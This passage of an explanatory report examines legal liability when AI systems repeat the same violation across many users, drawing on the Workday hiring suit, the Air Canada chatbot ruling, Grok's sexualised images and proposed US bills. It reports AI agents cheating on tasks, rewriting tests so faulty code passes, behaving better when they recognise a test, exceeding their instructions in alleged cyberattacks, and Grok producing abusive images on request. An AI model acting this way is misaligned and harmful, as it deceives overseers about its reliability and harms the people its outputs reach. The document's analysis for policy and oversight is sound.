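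On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to refuse those classes and break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data. If so, the court may be dealing with three policies, and it could divide the applicants by the feature that assessed them. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contained no ages. That could be a serious gap in an age claim, although Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation dates could stand in for missing ages.

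Workday also makes a weaker argument, that applicants report the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that did not. Most job applications fail anyway, so this similarity is weak evidence about whether older applicants failed more often where the AI was on. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

Private plaintiffs may have to bring most disparate impact claims. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the federal employment regulator and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports.

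### Air Canada: one answer, any number of customers

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the date on the ticket. According to another page on the site, they could not. Moffatt bought two flights for $1,630.36 and was unable to get the refund.

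In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The airline had denied that it could be liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument remarkable. It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate.

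The ruling is clearer about who is responsible for a chatbot's mistake than about how to handle the same mistake repeated across many customers. If 1,000 customers had received the same answer and lost the same amount, their claims would have totaled about $650,000. But each would have had to discover the mistake, find the evidence (Moffatt had kept a screenshot) and spend months pursuing a few hundred dollars. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. A fixed script would have misled everyone who asked the same question, while a generative model might have answered some of them correctly.

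### Grok: users who asked for the violation

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress or sexualise people in photographs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that the resulting images included at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images, an estimate that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, made from a sample.

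X could change Grok centrally. In January it limited image generation to paying users, and it later said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Also in January, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, the nearest equivalent to a permit suspension.

The formal investigations have taken far longer. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened its case on 12 January, and its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the case as open at its last update, on 14 October. That day Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting, according to Digital Policy Alert. In early December, nearly a year after the images appeared, neither Ofcom nor the European Commission, which had its own investigation, had announced a final decision or a fine.

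Neither inquiry treats each image as a separate offence by X. Ofcom judges whether a service has taken "appropriate steps" to protect people, so it would look at X's precautions as a whole. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports to the EU mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Those findings could affect the outcome more than the exact number of images.

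Responsibility also depends on where an image appears. Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* explains that British law treats an AI image posted on a social network as the user's content, but doesn't cover some chatbots that interact with only one person at a time. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026) reports that Ofcom's investigation doesn't include xAI, and that the regulator has said its powers over images made by standalone chatbots are limited. Ofcom might therefore be able to act on an image posted on a social network, but not on an identical image that the same model produced in a standalone chatbot.

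The EU's ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December. Vergnolle questions whether new bans are the best answer when regulators have not yet vigorously enforced existing rules.

A passenger cannot order a Waymo robotaxi past a stopped school bus, but a user asked Grok for each of these images and may have committed a crime by doing so. A company can fairly argue that it only supplied a tool when nobody expected the use, but this defence gets weaker as the images accumulate, because the company can see what people are asking for and decides whether the software complies.

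### Is notice of one violation notice of all?

Few courts will combine what a company's different employees know. Copies of a model don't raise that problem, because a company that learns of a fault in one copy has learned about the software they all share.

Notice of one violation should therefore usually count as notice for every instance of the same configuration, as long as they share its cause. On 8 February 2023, an Air Canada employee admitted that the airline's chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. A customer who got the same answer in March would have had a stronger case than Moffatt. The company could infer much less about other sessions from an error caused by one user's very unusual request.

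Notice is harder to establish when several companies are involved, because complaints go to the deployer while only the developer can repair the model. Workday said its contracts barred it from looking at applicants' data, although they made an exception for court orders. A developer in that position may not know what its software is doing. The law could require deployers to report serious violations to the developer, and the developer to warn everyone using the same version, so that none of them could claim ignorance once warned.

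Blycha and colleagues go further and argue that every deployer ought already to know such harm is possible, because incidents of agents exceeding their instructions have been published. This argument supports a claim of negligence more strongly than one of recklessness, because a deployer may never have read about those incidents.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI may test what a developer has to do after earlier incidents. The state sued on 16 November 2026 over several alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's agents and models, including one in July on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. California alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

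### A million runs

In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 per cent of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1 per cent. Over a million comparable runs, those rates would produce

1,000,000 × 0.008 = 8,000 events

1,000,000 × 0.041 = 41,000 events.

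Even the lower total averages about 22 a day over a year. A developer that publishes or reads such a figure has statistical knowledge that some runs will go wrong, without knowing which ones.

The average may also hide a fault concentrated in one scenario. If each of the 25 scenarios had the same number of runs, an agent that cheated in only one scenario would score 0.8 per cent by cheating in a fifth of its runs there, or 4 per cent by cheating in all of them.

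Rates in real use may not match these, for reasons deVadoss sets out. The overall rate depends on how often each situation arises. Suppose an agent cheats on 10 per cent of tasks it can't complete honestly and 0.1 per cent of the rest. If half the test tasks are impossible to complete honestly, it cheats about 5 per cent of the time, or in 50,000 cases per million tasks. If only one real task in 100 is impossible to complete honestly, the rate falls to about 0.2 per cent, or 2,000 cases of cheating per million.

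An agent may also behave better when it recognises a test. If the true failure rate is p, the agent recognises a test with probability d, and recognition cuts its failures by a share e, the test will show a rate of

p × (1 − d × e).

If the true rate were 4 per cent and d and e were both 90 per cent, the test would show a rate of 0.76 per cent. In this hypothetical example, the agent would look about five times safer than it is. A deployer can also change the prompts or tools after the test, which creates a configuration nobody has measured.

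deVadoss proposes that auditors secretly pick a random sample of real tasks in advance and judge the results afterwards, so that the agent can't tell which ones count. The auditors would need to be independent of the deployer and able to tell whether a task went wrong. deVadoss has tried the idea only on synthetic data, and it would be difficult to use where a violation leaves little trace.

Cheating on a task is not always illegal. An agent that rewrites a software test so that faulty code passes has cheated, but it has probably broken no law unless someone then sells the code as properly tested. An agent can also break the law while doing what its user asked, as Grok did. To set a fine or a restriction, a regulator would need to know how often agents violate a particular law, and a cheating rate is a poor substitute.

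### Liability without a guilty mind

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin's *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) assumes that software has no intentions for a court to discover and proposes objective standards instead. A court could ask whether the people and companies behind an agent took reasonable care, or it could presume that the agent intended the foreseeable results of its actions. Ayres and Balkin also argue that replacing a human with an AI should not reduce the care a company owes.

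The reasonable-care standard handles repetition fairly well because, as with a large fleet, wide use makes a precaution easier to justify. Presuming intent is riskier because if a model makes 8,000 foreseeable mistakes, each could count as an intentional wrong, even if the developer had taken every reasonable precaution.

Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) compares AI agents with human ones, such as employees and brokers. Both may know things their principals don't, use their discretion badly or serve someone else's interests. Kolt argues that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may work poorly for software that makes opaque decisions at great speed and scale. Replacing the agent is another remedy that works less well, since an employer can hire an honest broker in place of a dishonest one, but a new session of a faulty model has the same fault. Kolt's call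 for more visibility into what agents do is especially useful when many instances are running, because without identifiers and records nobody can tell whether a hundred complaints concern one model or many.

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers should build agents that refuse to break important laws even when their users tell them to. The law would give the agents duties without necessarily giving them rights. A refusal built into the model would apply to every hosted copy, and it could prevent violations from the start instead of relying on punishment after many have occurred. Such a refusal would have applied directly to many of the requests that Grok fulfilled.

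Such a duty would need a standard of proof, since no developer can promise that a model will never err. A legislature could require a low failure rate on serious offences, but that would bring back the problems with test rates. An agent that misunderstands a law will misapply it everywhere. Some violations do not appear in any single session. A screening agent might have a defensible reason for each rejection and still turn away too many applicants over 40, so a developer would have to examine its decisions in bulk.

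### Bills in Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to an operating permit because it would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

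The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, addresses liability most directly. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That would help victims who cannot show what anyone at the company knew, and give them a defendant even if they could not identify the deployer. The developer's total liability would also rise with the number of people harmed.

The draft's reach depends on how Congress defines "unintended". It seems to fit an agent that breaks into a stranger's computer while trying to finish an innocent task. It fits Grok's images less easily, because users asked for them. Moffatt might not count as a third party, because he used the chatbot as a customer.

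Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced an earlier bill, the AI LEAD Act, in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products. Individuals, groups of victims and state attorneys general could sue a developer over a defective design or inadequate warnings, and a deployer could be liable if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. That division suits repeated violations because it makes the developer responsible for faults in the model and the deployer responsible for faults in its changes. Plaintiffs would still have to work out whether the model or the changes caused the harm.

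The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse unless someone reintroduces it.
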